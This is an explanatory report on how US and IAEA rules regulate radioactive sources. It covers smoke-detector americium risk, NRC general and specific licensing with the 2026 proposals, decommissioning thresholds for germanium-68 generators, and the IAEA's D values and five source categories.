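Belanger and colleagues set the risk against the number of people who would otherwise die in fires. Between 7,500 and 12,000 Americans died in fires each year, about 70 percent of them at home. Earlier studies had estimated that smoke detectors could prevent between 41 and 89 percent of deaths in home fires. The team settled on 50 percent and assumed that two-thirds of homes would eventually have working detectors:

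7,500 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 2/3 = 1,750 lives a year

With 12,000 deaths, the same calculation gives 2,800.

There was little evidence from actual fires. Deaths in California houses and apartments fell by 22 percent between 1977 and 1978, when about a fifth of homes had detectors. Detectors can't explain the whole drop, because even if they prevented 89 percent of deaths in the homes that had them, total deaths would fall by only about 18 percent. Better evidence came from the Ontario Housing Corporation, which had put a detector in each of its 81,000 rental homes. In 1978 the detectors responded to 70 percent of 97 fires. In another 20 percent they were ineffective, often because someone had already discovered the fire by the time the detector sounded. In the remaining 10 percent they didn't work at all, nearly always because the occupants had disconnected them after false alarms.

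The team estimated that detectors would save between 15,000 and 51,000 lives for each fatal cancer they might cause. Using the NRC's current risk figure would lower that range to between about 2,700 and 9,300.

The comparison overstates americium's benefit, though, because a household could buy a photoelectric detector instead, which senses smoke with a beam of light and contains no radioactive material. Belanger and colleagues judged the two types about equally good at saving lives, with photoelectric detectors reacting faster to smoldering fires and ionization detectors to fast-burning ones. They preferred ionization detectors mainly because these were cheaper and perhaps slightly better in the fires that leave the least time to escape. Most of the 1,750 to 2,800 lives saved are therefore a benefit of smoke detectors in general. Americium lowers the price, so more homes have a detector,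 and it speeds up detection in certain fires. Because the risk is so small, those advantages were probably enough to justify using it in 1979, but the argument depends on the price of photoelectric detectors.

### A hundred million detectors

More than 100 million smoke detectors were in use in the United States by 2007, according to the NRC. At 1 microcurie each, 100 million of them contain:

100 million × 37,000 Bq = 3.7 trillion Bq, or 3.7 TBq

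The D value of americium-241, the activity that could cause severe injury if not under control, is 0.06 TBq. The detectors together hold about 62 times that. In one place, this would be a Category 2 amount, and its holder would need a specific license and security controls, neither of which is required when it is spread across the country in detectors.

Dispersal matters because severe injury requires a large dose to one person, and a household has only a few detectors. It would take about 1.6 million detectors to reach the D value, far more than even a large warehouse holds. Belanger and colleagues considered a fire at a manufacturer's warehouse with 100,000 detectors of 3 microcuries each, which together contain less than a fifth of the D value. They estimated that a firefighter would receive 20 mrem to the whole body and 430 mrem to the lungs.

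On the linear model, the expected number of cancer deaths depends only on the total dose, however many people share it. Suppose 125 million people live with two detectors each and all receive the full 0.002 mrem a year. Together they receive 250 person-rem a year, which means about one death every eight years on the NRC's risk estimate. Dispersal rules out the injuries that define the upper tiers, but the cancer risk is acceptable because the foil and the distance to the ceiling keep the doses so low.

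### David Hahn and the limits of counting by item

In the early 1990s David Hahn, a teenager in Commerce Township, Michigan, collected smoke detectors and other household products that contained radioactive material. He kept the material in a shed behind his mother's house and contaminated the shed. In 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency sent a crew to dismantle it, and the remains went to a radioactive waste site in Utah.

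Anyone could own the smoke detectors without a license, no rule limited how many, and regulators had no list that would have revealed a large collection. The law did limit what owners could do with the detectors. Section 30.20 exempts americium "in" a detector designed to protect people or property, so a source outside its detector loses that exemption, and Schedule B doesn't provide another. But this limit only stops people who know about it and care.

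Limits on each item work well against accidents and carelessness, the risks the dose studies considered, but less well against someone determined to gather many items. Even then, they limit the damage because each item contains so little radioactive material. Hahn's shed needed a federal cleanup, but the contamination stayed local and was far less hazardous than a cancer-therapy source. An item limit gives this protection only if a dangerous total would take more items than one person could plausibly collect, which is true of smoke detectors by a very large margin.

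### The proposal to end transfer reports

Since nobody counts detectors in homes, the NRC relies on distributors to report how many they have sold. Distributors had to report every year at first, every five years from 1983, and every year again from 2007. In May 2026 the NRC proposed to end the reports and instead have distributors keep their records and supply them on request. *Material Changes* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives smoke detectors as an example of the products affected.

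The agency says that distributors have not reported completely, clearly or on time, despite the annual requirement, and that it has seldom used what they sent. It already has decades of data and could ask for more. Ending the reports would also mean that distributors no longer have to prepare them and the NRC no longer has to store them. The savings can't be large, since the agency expects the whole package of changes to save about $3 million net, and this is a minor part of it.

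The NRC made the best case against the proposal in 2007, when it brought back annual reports. With reports only every five years, it couldn't easily tell how much radioactive material was reaching the public each year or spot new trends. Distributors often forgot to file. The gaps made the 2001 dose study harder to carry out and its results less certain. If companies neglect a report that is due every five years, they may not keep good records for a request that might never come. The NRC would also have to suspect a problem before making a request.

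Little would be lost by ending annual reports for smoke detectors, because the design is standard and the doses are well understood. Even a badly wrong count would hardly change the conclusion. The reports are more useful for new products under the broad exemptions in sections 30.19 and 30.20, where a sudden rise in sales could matter. The NRC could keep requiring them for those products and drop them for smoke detectors with 1 microcurie or less, much as it dropped the dose assessments in 2007.

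Comments on the proposal closed on July 2, 2026. Under the present rule, distributors must report each year's transfers by the following January 31. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance timeline puts the final rule two months after the January 2027 deadline, so if the schedule holds, distributors will still have to report their transfers for 2026.

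## Choosing between a general license and a specific license

Most radioactive sources in factories and hospitals are too hazardous to exempt, so their holders need a license. The regulation itself grants a general license, without an application, while a regulator issues a specific license only after reviewing an application.

Now that Indiana issues its own licenses, the NRC is responsible for about 2,500 specific licenses, or 11 percent of the national total. A change in NRC licensing therefore has little effect nationally unless the states adopt it too.

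### What a general license asks of its holder

The general licenses are in Part 31 of the NRC's regulations. Several cover narrow groups of items, such as luminous safety devices for aircraft and americium or radium sources for calibration, according to the NRC's *General License Uses of Nuclear Materials*. Section 31.5 is much broader, covering devices that measure thickness, density, level or chemical composition, and some that produce light or ionized air. Businesses, institutions and government agencies can use this license, but hobbyists can't.

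Section 31.5 relies mainly on the design of the device to keep people safe. The eCFR's *Certain detecting, measuring, gauging, or controlling devices* requires the device to come from a company licensed to distribute it. To get that license, the company must show that people with no training in radiation protection can operate the device safely. In a typical level gauge, a heavy metal housing surrounds the source and a shutter can close off the beam. Workers read the measurement on a display and have no reason to open the housing. Regulators review the design once, so they don't need to review every factory that buys the gauge.

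Most of the holder's duties are meant to keep the device in the condition regulators approved. The holder must leave the labels in place and follow the instructions on them. The holder must also have the source tested for leaks and the shutter checked every six months, or at the interval on the label. Devices that contain only tritium, or no more than 100 microcuries of another beta or gamma emitter, need no tests. If the label doesn't explain how to do a repair or an installation, the holder must use a company with a specific license for that work. If the shielding or shutter fails, or a test detects 0.005 microcuries or more of loose material, the holder must stop using the device immediately and report to the NRC within 30 days.

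The holder can't abandon the device or sell it to just anyone. The holder can transfer it to a company with a specific license to receive it, but must report the transfer within 30 days. The holder can transfer it to another general licensee only if the device stays in use where it is, as when a factory is sold, or if it is still in its shipping container at the site where it will first be used. The holder must also appoint a person who knows the rules and has the authority to make the company follow them. General licensees under section 31.5 must report accidents, thefts and losses, but they are exempt from the rest of the NRC's radiation protection standards, including the duty to monitor workers' doses.

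Above an activity level that depends on the isotope, the holder must also register the device every year and pay a fee. The levels are 10 millicuries for cesium-137, 1 millicurie for cobalt-60 and 0.1 millicurie for strontium-90, each exactly 1,000 times the exempt quantity. The level is 0.1 millicurie for radium-226 and 1 millicurie for americium-241, which is about the amount in a thousand smoke detectors. The NRC sends the holder a list of its devices, and the holder checks the list against the labels in a physical inventory, corrects it and certifies that it knows the rules. Each address counts as a separate licensee with its own fee.

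The rules are stricter for unused devices, which a holder may keep for only two years unless they are on standby for future use and the holder takes an inventory every three months. The NRC's May proposal would extend the limit to three years and require an inventory only every six months. The NRC points out that holders of specific licenses, whose sources often have fewer built-in protections, already count theirs every six months. That is a good argument for less frequent inventories, but the case for the extra year is weaker. The NRC says a company may need more than two years to collect bids and arrange disposal, but an unwanted gauge is easier to forget the longer it sits in a storeroom.

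### What an applicant for a specific license has to show

A paving contractor that wants a portable gauge has to apply under section 30.32 of the NRC's regulations or a state's equivalent, and pay a fee. The contractor lists each radionuclide, the largest amount it wants to hold, and its intended use of the material. For a sealed source, it also gives the manufacturer and model, so that a reviewer can look up the design in the Sealed Source and Device Registry, a national collection of safety evaluations. The contractor describes where it will store the gauge, who will be in charge of radiation safety, what training the users have, and how it will handle inventories, leak tests and emergencies.

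Section 30.33 sets the conditions for approval. The purpose must be one that the Atomic Energy Act allows, the equipment and facilities must be adequate to protect health and property, and the applicant must have enough training and experience to use the material safely. Radiography, medicine and some other uses have further requirements. A reviewer needs judgment to apply most of these conditions, but a further requirement for very large holdings depends more directly on amount. To hold more than the activities listed in section 30.72, an applicant must either submit an emergency plan or show that a release would be unlikely to give anyone off the site a dose of more than 1 rem.

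The reviewer and the applicant then exchange questions and answers until they agree on what the applicant will do, and the license makes those commitments binding. After that, the holder pays an annual fee and receives inspections. If the contractor wants to replace its radiation safety officer or add a storage site, it has to apply for an amendment, and the reviewer may ask more questions.

According to the NRC, most portable gauge licenses have the same conditions and differ only in names and addresses. If so, reviewers spend much of their time confirming that each new contractor has made the usual commitments. Before the gauge arrives, though, they may still catch an applicant who has nowhere secure to keep it or whose safety officer has no relevant training.

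### A factory, a road crew and a hospital

The table compares three holders, with typical amounts of material.

| | Factory with a fixed level gauge | Road crew with a portable gauge | Hospital imaging department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 5 curies of cesium-137 | 0.01 curie of cesium-137 and 0.05 curie of americium-241 | Several curies of molybdenum-99, which decays into technetium-99m |
| Where it is during use | Inside a housing fixed to a tank | In a gauge on the ground, often with the cesium on a rod below the surface | In patients |
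| What safety mostly depends on | The design of the device | The operator | Physicians and technologists |
| License | General, with yearly registration | Specific | Specific |

The factory has 500 times as much cesium as the road crew, yet the factory doesn't have to submit an application. Its gauge stays in one place and works the same way whoever owns the factory. The road crew carries its gauge from site to site in a truck and uses it near heavy machinery. To measure density, the operator often lowers the cesium out of its shielding and into a hole in the ground. A careful crew can do this safely for years, but a regulator can't tell from the gauge's design whether the crew is careful.

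The hospital may have about as much activity as the factory, but in a material whose activity halves every 66 hours instead of every 30 years. Its staff draw the technetium out of its container and inject it into people, so no housing can protect people the way the factory's does. The rules focus on the staff instead. One route for a physician to qualify to supervise this kind of imaging requires 700 hours of training and experience.

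The choice between a general and a specific license depends mainly on what keeps the radiation away from people. Section 31.5 sets no upper limit on activity, although each device's approval does. The amount of material matters more for additional duties, such as registration, security and emergency planning.

### The proposed standard general license

The "standard general license" that the NRC proposed in May 2026 would cover five kinds of use that now require a specific license: certain fixed gauges, portable gauges, some diagnostic medical uses, certain analytical equipment, and some laboratory tests on samples outside the body. A company would file a registration form at least 30 days before acquiring the material, and would then need a validated copy from the agency with a registration number. It could use the material at up to five permanent locations.

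Despite its name, the new general license has more in common with a specific license than with the general license in section 31.5. A contractor with a portable gauge would still need a radiation safety officer, users who had taken a safety course and practiced with the gauge, leak tests, an inventory every six months, and written procedures for emergencies and security. The contractor would also have to meet the radiation protection standards from which section 31.5 exempts its holders. Inspections would be equivalent to those for specific licenses. The contractor would mainly avoid the review. The NRC has written the conditions it usually puts in these specific licenses into the proposed regulation, and the contractor would promise to follow them. To change its address or safety officer, the contractor would give 30 days' notice instead of applying for an amendment.

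The new license would exclude larger hazards by capping a holder's total inventory in three ways. The total would have to stay below the Category 2 level, where the NRC's main security rules begin. It would also have to stay below the amounts that require a financial guarantee for decommissioning (cleaning up and closing the site) and below those at which the holder may need an emergency plan.

The first cap would affect users very differently. With the amounts in the table above, a contractor could own nearly 290 portable gauges before reaching it:

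0.01 ÷ 27 + 0.05 ÷ 16.2 ≈ 0.0035 of the limit per gauge

The divisors are the Category 2 levels for cesium-137 and americium-241, in curies. A factory with 5 curies of cesium in each fixed gauge could have only five gauges, since a sixth would bring the total to 30 curies, over the cap. The cap would rarely affect a road contractor, but a large plant might need a specific license because of it.

The NRC argues that an individual review adds too little to justify its cost when the work is low-risk and licensees do it in much the same way. The new license would have lower application and annual fees, and neither the agency nor licensees would have to handle amendment requests. The argument is strong in the case of portable gauges, if their licenses are as uniform as the agency says.

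The saving in paperwork is less clear. The NRC assumes that 398 respondents a year would use the new form instead of the application form. It expects them to spend about 1,711 fewer hours on applications, but it also expects 882 hours on the new form and about 1,490 more hours of records and reports under Part 31, for a net increase of about 660 hours. Holders probably already keep some of those records under their license conditions, so the real increase may be smaller or nonexistent. The figures also leave out the time regulators would save on reviews. The NRC asked the public how many holders would switch, and what the costs and benefits would be.

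### Objections from the states and from radiologists

In *Comments of the New Mexico Environment Department*, James Kenney (2026), who heads the department, supports the new license in principle but warns that it would shift work without necessarily reducing it. Staff would do fewer reviews but would have to manage registrations, check compliance and take more enforcement action. States often fund their programs with license fees, so lower fees could leave them with less money for that work. New Mexico would also have to amend its regulations and fee schedules, which requires legal review, public notice and a commission's approval. Kenney calls for federal funding or help in raising state fees, and wants the NRC to specify how often states should inspect the new licensees.

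The NRC partly addresses this by not requiring states to offer the new license. But a state that declined would still have to let contractors licensed elsewhere work there temporarily, even though no regulator had reviewed their applications, and its suppliers would have to accept the new license as proof that a buyer may receive the material. In *Modern Rules for Everyday Radioactive Materials*, the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors nuclear power, says it thinks the idea is worth taking seriously but reports that the states have been "notably cool" about adopting it. The institute fears that an optional license could fragment the national system instead of simplifying it. States administer about 89 percent of specific licenses, so the proposal's success depends heavily on their support.

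The states' radiation officials also asked the NRC for more time, in a letter from the chair of their professional association, the Conference of Radiation Control Program Directors (Mulligan, 2026, *Request for a 60-Day Extension to Review Proposed Regulation*), but the NRC kept its original 45-day comment period.

Physicians are mainly concerned about who could use the medical version of the new license. It would cover technetium-99m and seven other listed radionuclides in certain diagnostic procedures, at fixed sites only. The American College of Radiology's *Modernizing NRC Regulations for Byproduct Material Use* (2026) notes that regulators would rely on inspections and "reactive enforcement" instead of checking applications and amendments in advance. The college, which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, supports the new license only if the current training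 requirements for physicians remain.

That condition matters because the NRC is planning separate changes to medical licensing, which could include the training rules. A regulator can safely stop reviewing clinics in advance if it knows that a well-trained physician is in charge, and it might relax the training rules if it still reviewed each clinic. If it did both, a clinic that wasn't competent might treat patients before an inspector noticed. The objection is much weaker for a road contractor, whose users need only a safety course and some practice under either license.

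The contractor needs a specific license until the standard general license takes effect, which on the current schedule would be about the end of April 2027. A Nuclear Innovation Alliance schedule (2025) listed the final rule for November 23, 2026, but the date has since slipped to March 31, 2027. The NRC proposed that the license take effect 30 days after the rule is published. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives July 27, 2026 as the date of the medical licensing proposal and lists the same expected final date for both rules.

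### When a table of amounts misfires

Where amount does decide a holder's duties, a poorly maintained table can make the rules inconsistent. Section 31.11, a general license for laboratory tests, limits a prepackaged vial to 10 microcuries of carbon-14, even though anyone may own 100 microcuries without a license. The NRC hasn't updated these vial limits since 1968 and now proposes to raise four of them.

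A more serious case involves germanium-68, which decays into gallium-68 with a half-life of about 271 days. Hospitals keep the germanium in a small device called a generator and draw off the gallium as it forms. They attach the gallium to a molecule that collects in certain tumors, which then show up on a PET (positron emission tomography) scan. Gallium-68 has a half-life of only 68 minutes, so being able to make it in the hospital is very convenient.

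The problem came from the decommissioning rules. A holder of unsealed material with a half-life over 120 days must guarantee money for cleanup if it has more than a certain multiple of the amount listed in Appendix B to Part 30. Germanium-68 isn't on that list. Accelerators produce it, and the NRC had no authority over accelerator-made material until Congress extended its powers in 2005. Unlisted beta and gamma emitters have a default value of 0.1 microcurie, which is as strict as the lowest value for any listed one.

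That small default led to very large guarantees. The table shows the thresholds under the default and under the 10-microcurie value the NRC now proposes for germanium-68.

| What the holder must provide | Multiple of the listed amount | With the default of 0.1 microcurie | With the proposed 10 microcuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee of $225,000 | More than 1,000 | Above 0.1 millicurie | Above 10 millicuries |
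| Guarantee of $1,125,000 | More than 10,000 | Above 1 millicurie | Above 100 millicuries |
| Decommissioning funding plan | More than 100,000 | Above 10 millicuries | Above 1,000 millicuries |

A new generator may contain 50 millicuries of germanium. Under the default, a hospital would need a full funding plan, with its own estimate of the cleanup costs and a guarantee to cover them. The plan might call for less money than the fixed $1,125,000, but the hospital has to prepare it and the regulator has to review it. Yet almost all of the germanium would decay without any cleanup, leaving about 4 microcuries after ten years.

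The NRC's medical advisory committee concluded in 2015 that these requirements were preventing or deterring the use of promising gallium-68 scans. In 2017 the Organization of Agreement States petitioned the agency to list the missing radionuclides, saying that licensing delays were compromising patients' health. The NRC gave some users of the generators conditional exemptions, but others had to request the same relief one at a time. The agency published the basis for a correction in 2022 and included the correction in its May 2026 proposal, nearly eleven years after the committee's report.

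The agency's own table of amounts that require a warning label, in Part 20, already has a better value for germanium-68, 10 microcuries. The proposal would copy most of that table into Appendix B, which would raise every threshold for germanium a hundredfold. Kenney and the Breakthrough Institute both support updating the amounts. Under the proposal, the hospital with a 50-millicurie generator would still need a $225,000 guarantee, but no funding plan. It would still need a specific license, because the medical version of the standard general license excludes germanium generators.

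The NRC would keep its current values where those in Part 20 are stricter. The current values for americium-241, plutonium-239 and several others are ten times higher than those in Part 20. The agency says that since the guarantees began in 1988 it hasn't found a holder of these materials without enough money for cleanup. That is a fair reason not to impose new costs on them, but it means that the numbers in the table reflect experience and convenience as well as hazard.

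The default of 0.1 microcurie would also stay. Regulators have good reason to be cautious about a material they haven't assessed, since a higher default could leave the public paying to clean up a contaminated building. But users of the next useful radionuclide missing from the list will face the same guarantees as users of germanium-68, and will have to seek exemptions until the NRC amends the table again.

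## Ranking sources from Category 1 to Category 5

Licensing depends mainly on the protections that keep a source's radiation away from people. The IAEA's five categories rank sources by the harm they could do if those protections failed. Regulators divide a source's activity, A, by the D value of its radionuclide, which is the activity that could cause severe injury. A higher A/D ratio means a more dangerous source, and the ratio largely determines its category.

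The method comes from the IAEA's 2005 safety guide, *Categorization of Radioactive Sources* (RS-G-1.9). The agency reviews its safety standards for possible revision five years after publication, but its catalogue entry for the guide shows no later edition. Countries still rely on the guide. For example, the Jamaican government's *Categorization of Generators and other Radiation Sources* (2025) cites it as the reference for its own list of categories.

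### The D value

The IAEA counts an injury as severe if it kills someone, threatens their life or permanently reduces their quality of life. Burns that need surgery, cataracts, permanent sterility and thyroid damage that requires lifelong treatment all count, but reddened skin does not.

The IAEA's *Dangerous quantities of radioactive material (D-values)* (2006) explains how the agency calculated D values for hundreds of radionuclides. The agency worked out two amounts for each radionuclide, one for an intact source without shielding and one for material that has escaped from its capsule and spread.

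For an intact source, the IAEA considered a person who carries it in a pocket for 10 hours, which kills the tissue next to the source. It also considered a person who spends 100 hours one meter away, which damages bone marrow throughout the body. For dispersed material, the agency considered leaks, fires and explosions, after which people might breathe in the material, swallow it or get it on their skin.

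The calculation for a source carried in a pocket uses a dose of 25 Gy, the threshold for tissue death, at a depth of 2 cm. The depth is based on medical experience after an accident in Georgia, which showed that doctors could treat dead tissue in places such as the thigh without a lasting loss of quality of life, as long as the dose fell below 25 Gy within about 2 cm of the source. The limit for the person one meter away is 1 Gy to the bone marrow.

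At Sandia National Laboratories, Padilla, Olivas and colleagues (2022), in *Calculation of Dangerous Values for Radionuclides*, worked through the steps for cesium-137. One terabecquerel (TBq) in a pocket would deliver about 21.2 Gy an hour to the tissue, so:

activity = 25 Gy ÷ (10 hours × 21.2 Gy per hour per TBq) ≈ 0.118 TBq

A source one meter away would need 0.289 TBq to reach the bone marrow limit in 100 hours. The lowest result for dispersed cesium is about 21 TBq. The IAEA takes the smallest of all these results and rounds it down to one significant digit, which gives cesium-137 a D value of 0.1 TBq.

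| Radionuclide | Dangerous amount if intact (TBq) | Dangerous amount if dispersed (TBq) | D value (TBq) | D value (curies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt-60 | 0.03 | 30 | 0.03 | 0.8 |
| Americium-241 | 8 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.6 |
| Cesium-137 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.1 | 2.7 |

Cobalt, a gamma emitter, is much more dangerous as a solid object, while americium, an alpha emitter, is more dangerous once people can inhale it. Nobody can know in advance whether a lost source will stay in one piece, so using the smaller of the two dangerous amounts covers both possibilities.

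The disadvantage is that the ratio doesn't show which danger applies. One TBq of americium and 0.5 TBq of cobalt both have an A/D ratio of about 17. But while both sources are intact, the cobalt is 17 times the dangerous amount and the americium is only an eighth of it. The ranking therefore exaggerates the danger of a sealed americium source while its capsule holds. The guide warns readers not to work backward from a D value to the dose a source would give.

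The IAEA tried to make its assumptions realistic because it thought excessive caution would waste resources and give the public a false idea of the risk.

The agency needed its first D values quickly, so it relied on existing guidance and professional judgment. It later recalculated them with models of how likely a dose is to cause injury. The results agreed well, and it kept the original values. The agreement is less reassuring for cesium because, in the calculations by Padilla and colleagues, both methods use the same 25 Gy and the same dose rate for the pocket, so they had to arrive at the same 0.118 TBq. Inhalation is a better test because the two methods use different organs and dose limits. They gave 20.7 and 25.3 TBq, which is close for a calculation of this kind.

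### The four boundaries

The table gives the boundaries, the guide's descriptions in shortened form, and some typical uses.

| Category | A/D ratio | What the source could do without shielding | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Would probably kill someone who stayed close to it for a few minutes to an hour | Cobalt machines for cancer therapy, sterilization plants, radioisotope thermoelectric generators |
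| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | Could permanently injure someone who handled it for minutes to hours, and possibly kill someone close to it for hours to days | Radiography cameras, high-dose-rate brachytherapy |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | Could permanently injure someone who handled it for some hours; unlikely to kill, but could do so over days to weeks | Fixed gauges with high-activity sources, well logging |
| 4 | 0.01 to 1 | Very unlikely to injure anyone permanently; might cause a temporary injury after many hours of handling or many weeks nearby | Portable gauges, static eliminators, bone densitometers |
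| 5 | Below 0.01 but above the exempt activity | Could not permanently injure anyone | X-ray fluorescence analyzers, small permanent implants for cancer |

Radioisotope thermoelectric generators turn the heat of radioactive decay into electricity, often in remote places. In brachytherapy, doctors put a small source inside or next to a tumor. Well loggers lower a source into a borehole to study the surrounding rock.

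The boundary at 1 follows from the definition of the D value, since a source above it could cause severe injury. The boundary at 10 comes from the IAEA's work on emergencies, which found that a source at ten times the D value could give someone a life-threatening dose in a relatively short time.

The other two boundaries depend much more on judgment. The IAEA added one at 1,000 because thermoelectric generators would otherwise have shared the category above 10 with high-dose-rate brachytherapy sources, which are far weaker. It added another at 0.01 because so many different uses fall below 1. For both numbers it cites operational experience, professional judgment and lessons from accidents, but no dose calculation.

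The boundary at 1,000 doesn't separate the two uses that prompted it. IAEA's *Categorization of radioactive sources* (2003), the technical report that the guide took its system from, gives typical activities for each use. A typical generator has an A/D ratio of 740 if it runs on strontium-90 and 170 if it runs on plutonium-238. By ratio alone, both would fall in the same category as a typical cobalt brachytherapy source, which has a ratio of 12. A boundary at 100 would have separated the generators from the brachytherapy source, but it would also have divided cobalt radiography cameras, whose ratios run from 14 to 250, between two categories. The IAEA kept the boundary at 1,000 and assigned all the generators to Category 1 anyway.

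Categories 1 and 5 are very wide. Category 1 has no upper limit, so it includes both a therapy source with a ratio just above 1,000 and a sterilization plant whose cobalt typically has a combined ratio of about 5 million. Category 5 starts at the exempt activity. For cesium-137, it runs from 10,000 Bq to a billion Bq, 100,000 times as much.

The IAEA thought that more than five categories would imply more precision than the method has and make the system harder to apply. With too few, countries might have subdivided them in different ways, making the scale inconsistent between countries. For the same reasons, the guide advises against subdividing the five.

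### Where judgment overrides the number

The A/D ratio gives only an initial ranking. The IAEA then considered how people use each kind of source, whether they move it from place to place, how closely they supervise it and how often it has caused accidents. The guide calls this step "necessarily subjective".

The IAEA moved the generators up to Category 1 because they often stand unattended in remote places and may contain large amounts of plutonium or strontium. It moved radiography with ytterbium-169 up to Category 2 because radiography sources in general have caused a relatively large number of accidents. The strongest cobalt level gauges have a ratio of about 12, which would put them in Category 2, but the IAEA assigned all fixed level gauges to Category 3 because most are weaker and people seldom have access to the strongest ones.

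Such changes are common. The 2003 report assigns a category to 68 combinations of use and radionuclide. For 23 of them, the typical activity alone would have led to a different category. The IAEA chose the more dangerous category in 22 of those 23 cases.

The exception is the americium-beryllium source used in well logging. Its typical ratio is 12, but the IAEA put well logging in Category 3. This is surprising, because crews carry these sources from site to site, and mobility is one of the IAEA's reasons for moving a source to a more dangerous category. The agency probably wanted to keep each use within one category where it could, and chose Category 3 as a compromise because the cesium and californium sources also used in well logging have typical ratios below 1.

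Adjusting for accidents and supervision makes the categories more useful to a regulator, who cares about how likely an injury is as well as how bad it would be, but it makes the plain descriptions less accurate. Judging by its ratio of 0.62, a typical ytterbium radiography source is very unlikely to injure anyone permanently. But it is in Category 2, whose sources are described as able to cause permanent injury within minutes to hours.

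Some sources have no assigned category. Calibration sources range from very weak to over 100 TBq, so regulators have to consider them one at a time. The 2003 report also leaves plutonium-powered pacemakers unassigned, although their typical ratio of 1.9 would put them in Category 3. When regulators don't know what a source is for, as may happen when it crosses a border, they can categorize it by the ratio alone.

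### A smoke detector, a portable gauge and a cobalt source

A smoke detector with 1 microcurie of americium-241 has an activity of 37,000 Bq, and the D value is 60 billion Bq:

A/D = 37,000 ÷ 60,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000006

With this ratio and an activity above the IAEA's exempt level, the detector belongs in Category 5, but its owner has no reason to rank it because it is exempt as a product. Even the 80-microcurie model from 1969 had a ratio of only 0.00005.

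Now take a portable gauge with 1.48 billion Bq (1.48 GBq) of americium-241 mixed with beryllium, which gives off neutrons for measuring moisture, and 0.37 GBq of cesium-137 for measuring density. When two sources are in the same device, the ratios are added together. The D values are 60 and 100 GBq:

A/D = 1.48 ÷ 60 + 0.37 ÷ 100 ≈ 0.025 + 0.004 ≈ 0.028

The gauge is in Category 4. The americium accounts for nearly all of the ratio, and the cesium alone would be in Category 5. Here too the number reflects the danger of inhaling americium, which could happen only if the capsule broke. The mixture has the same D value as americium alone.

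The third example is a new cobalt-60 source of 40 TBq, near the bottom of the range for cancer-therapy machines:

A/D = 40 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 1,333

That puts it in Category 1. With a half-life of 5.3 years, the source drops to 30 TBq, where the ratio is 1,000, after:

5.3 years × log₂(40 ÷ 30) ≈ 2.2 years

It then keeps moving down through the categories, as long as nobody replaces it.

| Age of the source | Activity | A/D ratio | Category by the number |
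|---|---|---|---|
| New | 40 TBq | 1,333 | 1 |
| Just over 2.2 years | Just under 30 TBq | Just under 1,000 | 2 |
| About 37 years | 0.3 TBq | 10 | 3 |
| About 55 years | 0.03 TBq | 1 | 4 |
| About 90 years | 0.0003 TBq | 0.01 | 5 |

The source changes very little on the day it enters Category 2. It would give someone one meter away the dose that causes radiation sickness in about three minutes when new, and in about four minutes after 2.2 years.

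The date is also less exact than it looks. If the IAEA rounded cobalt's D value down to one digit, as it did for cesium, the unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.03 to just under 0.04 TBq. The Category 1 boundary would then be between 30 and 40 TBq, and rounding could account for the whole 2.2 years. Regulators need a boundary, but a source just below it deserves nearly the same care as one just above it.

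The category changes only if the regulator uses the number to set it. The guide puts cancer-therapy sources in Category 1 as a group, so a regulator who follows its list would keep the source in that category for as long as it remains in a therapy machine.

The americium gauge would stay in Category 4 for more than five centuries, because americium has a half-life of about 430 years.

A few radionuclides become more dangerous with age because they decay into more dangerous ones. Plutonium-241, for example, turns into americium-241, whose D value is 50 times smaller. To allow for this, the IAEA calculated each D value for the most dangerous mixture that would form within ten years, and expressed it as the initial activity of the original material. Unlike a holder of cobalt, a holder of plutonium-241 therefore can't assume that the material becomes less dangerous as its activity falls.

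### From three categories to five

The IAEA began work on the ranking after a 1998 conference in Dijon, France, on the safety and security of radioactive sources. In 1999 its board approved an action plan that called for a system of categories, so that regulators could decide which sources to bring under control first.

The first version, IAEA's *Categorization of radiation sources* (2000), also known as TECDOC-1191, had three categories and no numerical boundaries. It sorted sources by use:

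| Category in 2000 | Uses |
|---|---|
| 1 | Industrial radiography, cancer therapy with an external source, irradiators |
| 2 | Brachytherapy, well logging, fixed gauges with high-activity sources |
| 3 | Fixed gauges with lower-activity sources |

The IAEA argued that activity alone wasn't enough to rank sources by danger. A self-luminous sign, for example, may contain a lot of tritium and still be relatively safe. The IAEA also considered the half-life and form of the material, whether the source was portable, whether it left its shielding during use, and whether the owner could afford to dispose of it. An owner who can't may put an old source into storage and eventually lose track of it. The report left out consumer products because they contain so little material.

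Past accidents strongly influenced this first version. The IAEA reviewed accident records and found that iridium-192, which is common in radiography, was most often involved in accidents that caused deterministic injuries. Cobalt-60 came second, and cesium-137 was a distant third. Radiography caused more accidents than cancer therapy, but therapy sources caused a larger share of the deaths because they were stronger and exposed more people. In radiography accidents that involved a loss of control, 75 percent of the causes were operator errors or failures to follow procedures, and 25 percent were equipment faults.

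Most of these cases began when a source left its owner's control and reached people who didn't recognize it. Some of the devices carried the standard radiation symbol, but many people evidently didn't understand it as a warning. When the IAEA later set its D values, it used the situations seen in these accidents, in which people had put small, shiny sources in their pockets, left unshielded sources in occupied rooms and broken capsules open.

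Accident records are a limited basis for ranking because they reflect the controls that existed at the time, so a very dangerous source with good protection could look safe. Sterilization plants have far more activity than radiography cameras, but they are relatively few and have thick walls and interlocks. A ranking based only on the number of accidents would have put them too low.

The IAEA soon found that the three categories covered too few uses. In July 2003 it replaced them with the five-category system, in the report TECDOC-1344. The main improvement was the A/D ratio, which lets a regulator rank a source that isn't on any list, such as one in a new kind of device. The agency had considered comparing radionuclides by the limits in its transport rules, but it chose the D values it had developed for emergency planning because they already measured the potential for severe injury.

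The ratio separated uses that had previously shared a category. A typical cobalt source for cancer therapy has a ratio of about 4,900, compared with 74 for a typical cobalt radiography source, so radiography moved to Category 2. Experience with accidents kept the weaker radiography sources from dropping below Category 2.

The 2005 guide kept the boundaries and gave the system a higher status. Committees with experts from many countries review the IAEA's safety guides before publication, and the Code of Conduct uses the same system for Categories 1 to 3. The guide also changed the description of Category 5 sources from "not dangerous" in the 2003 report to "most unlikely to be dangerous", and added that they could still give people doses above the legal limits.

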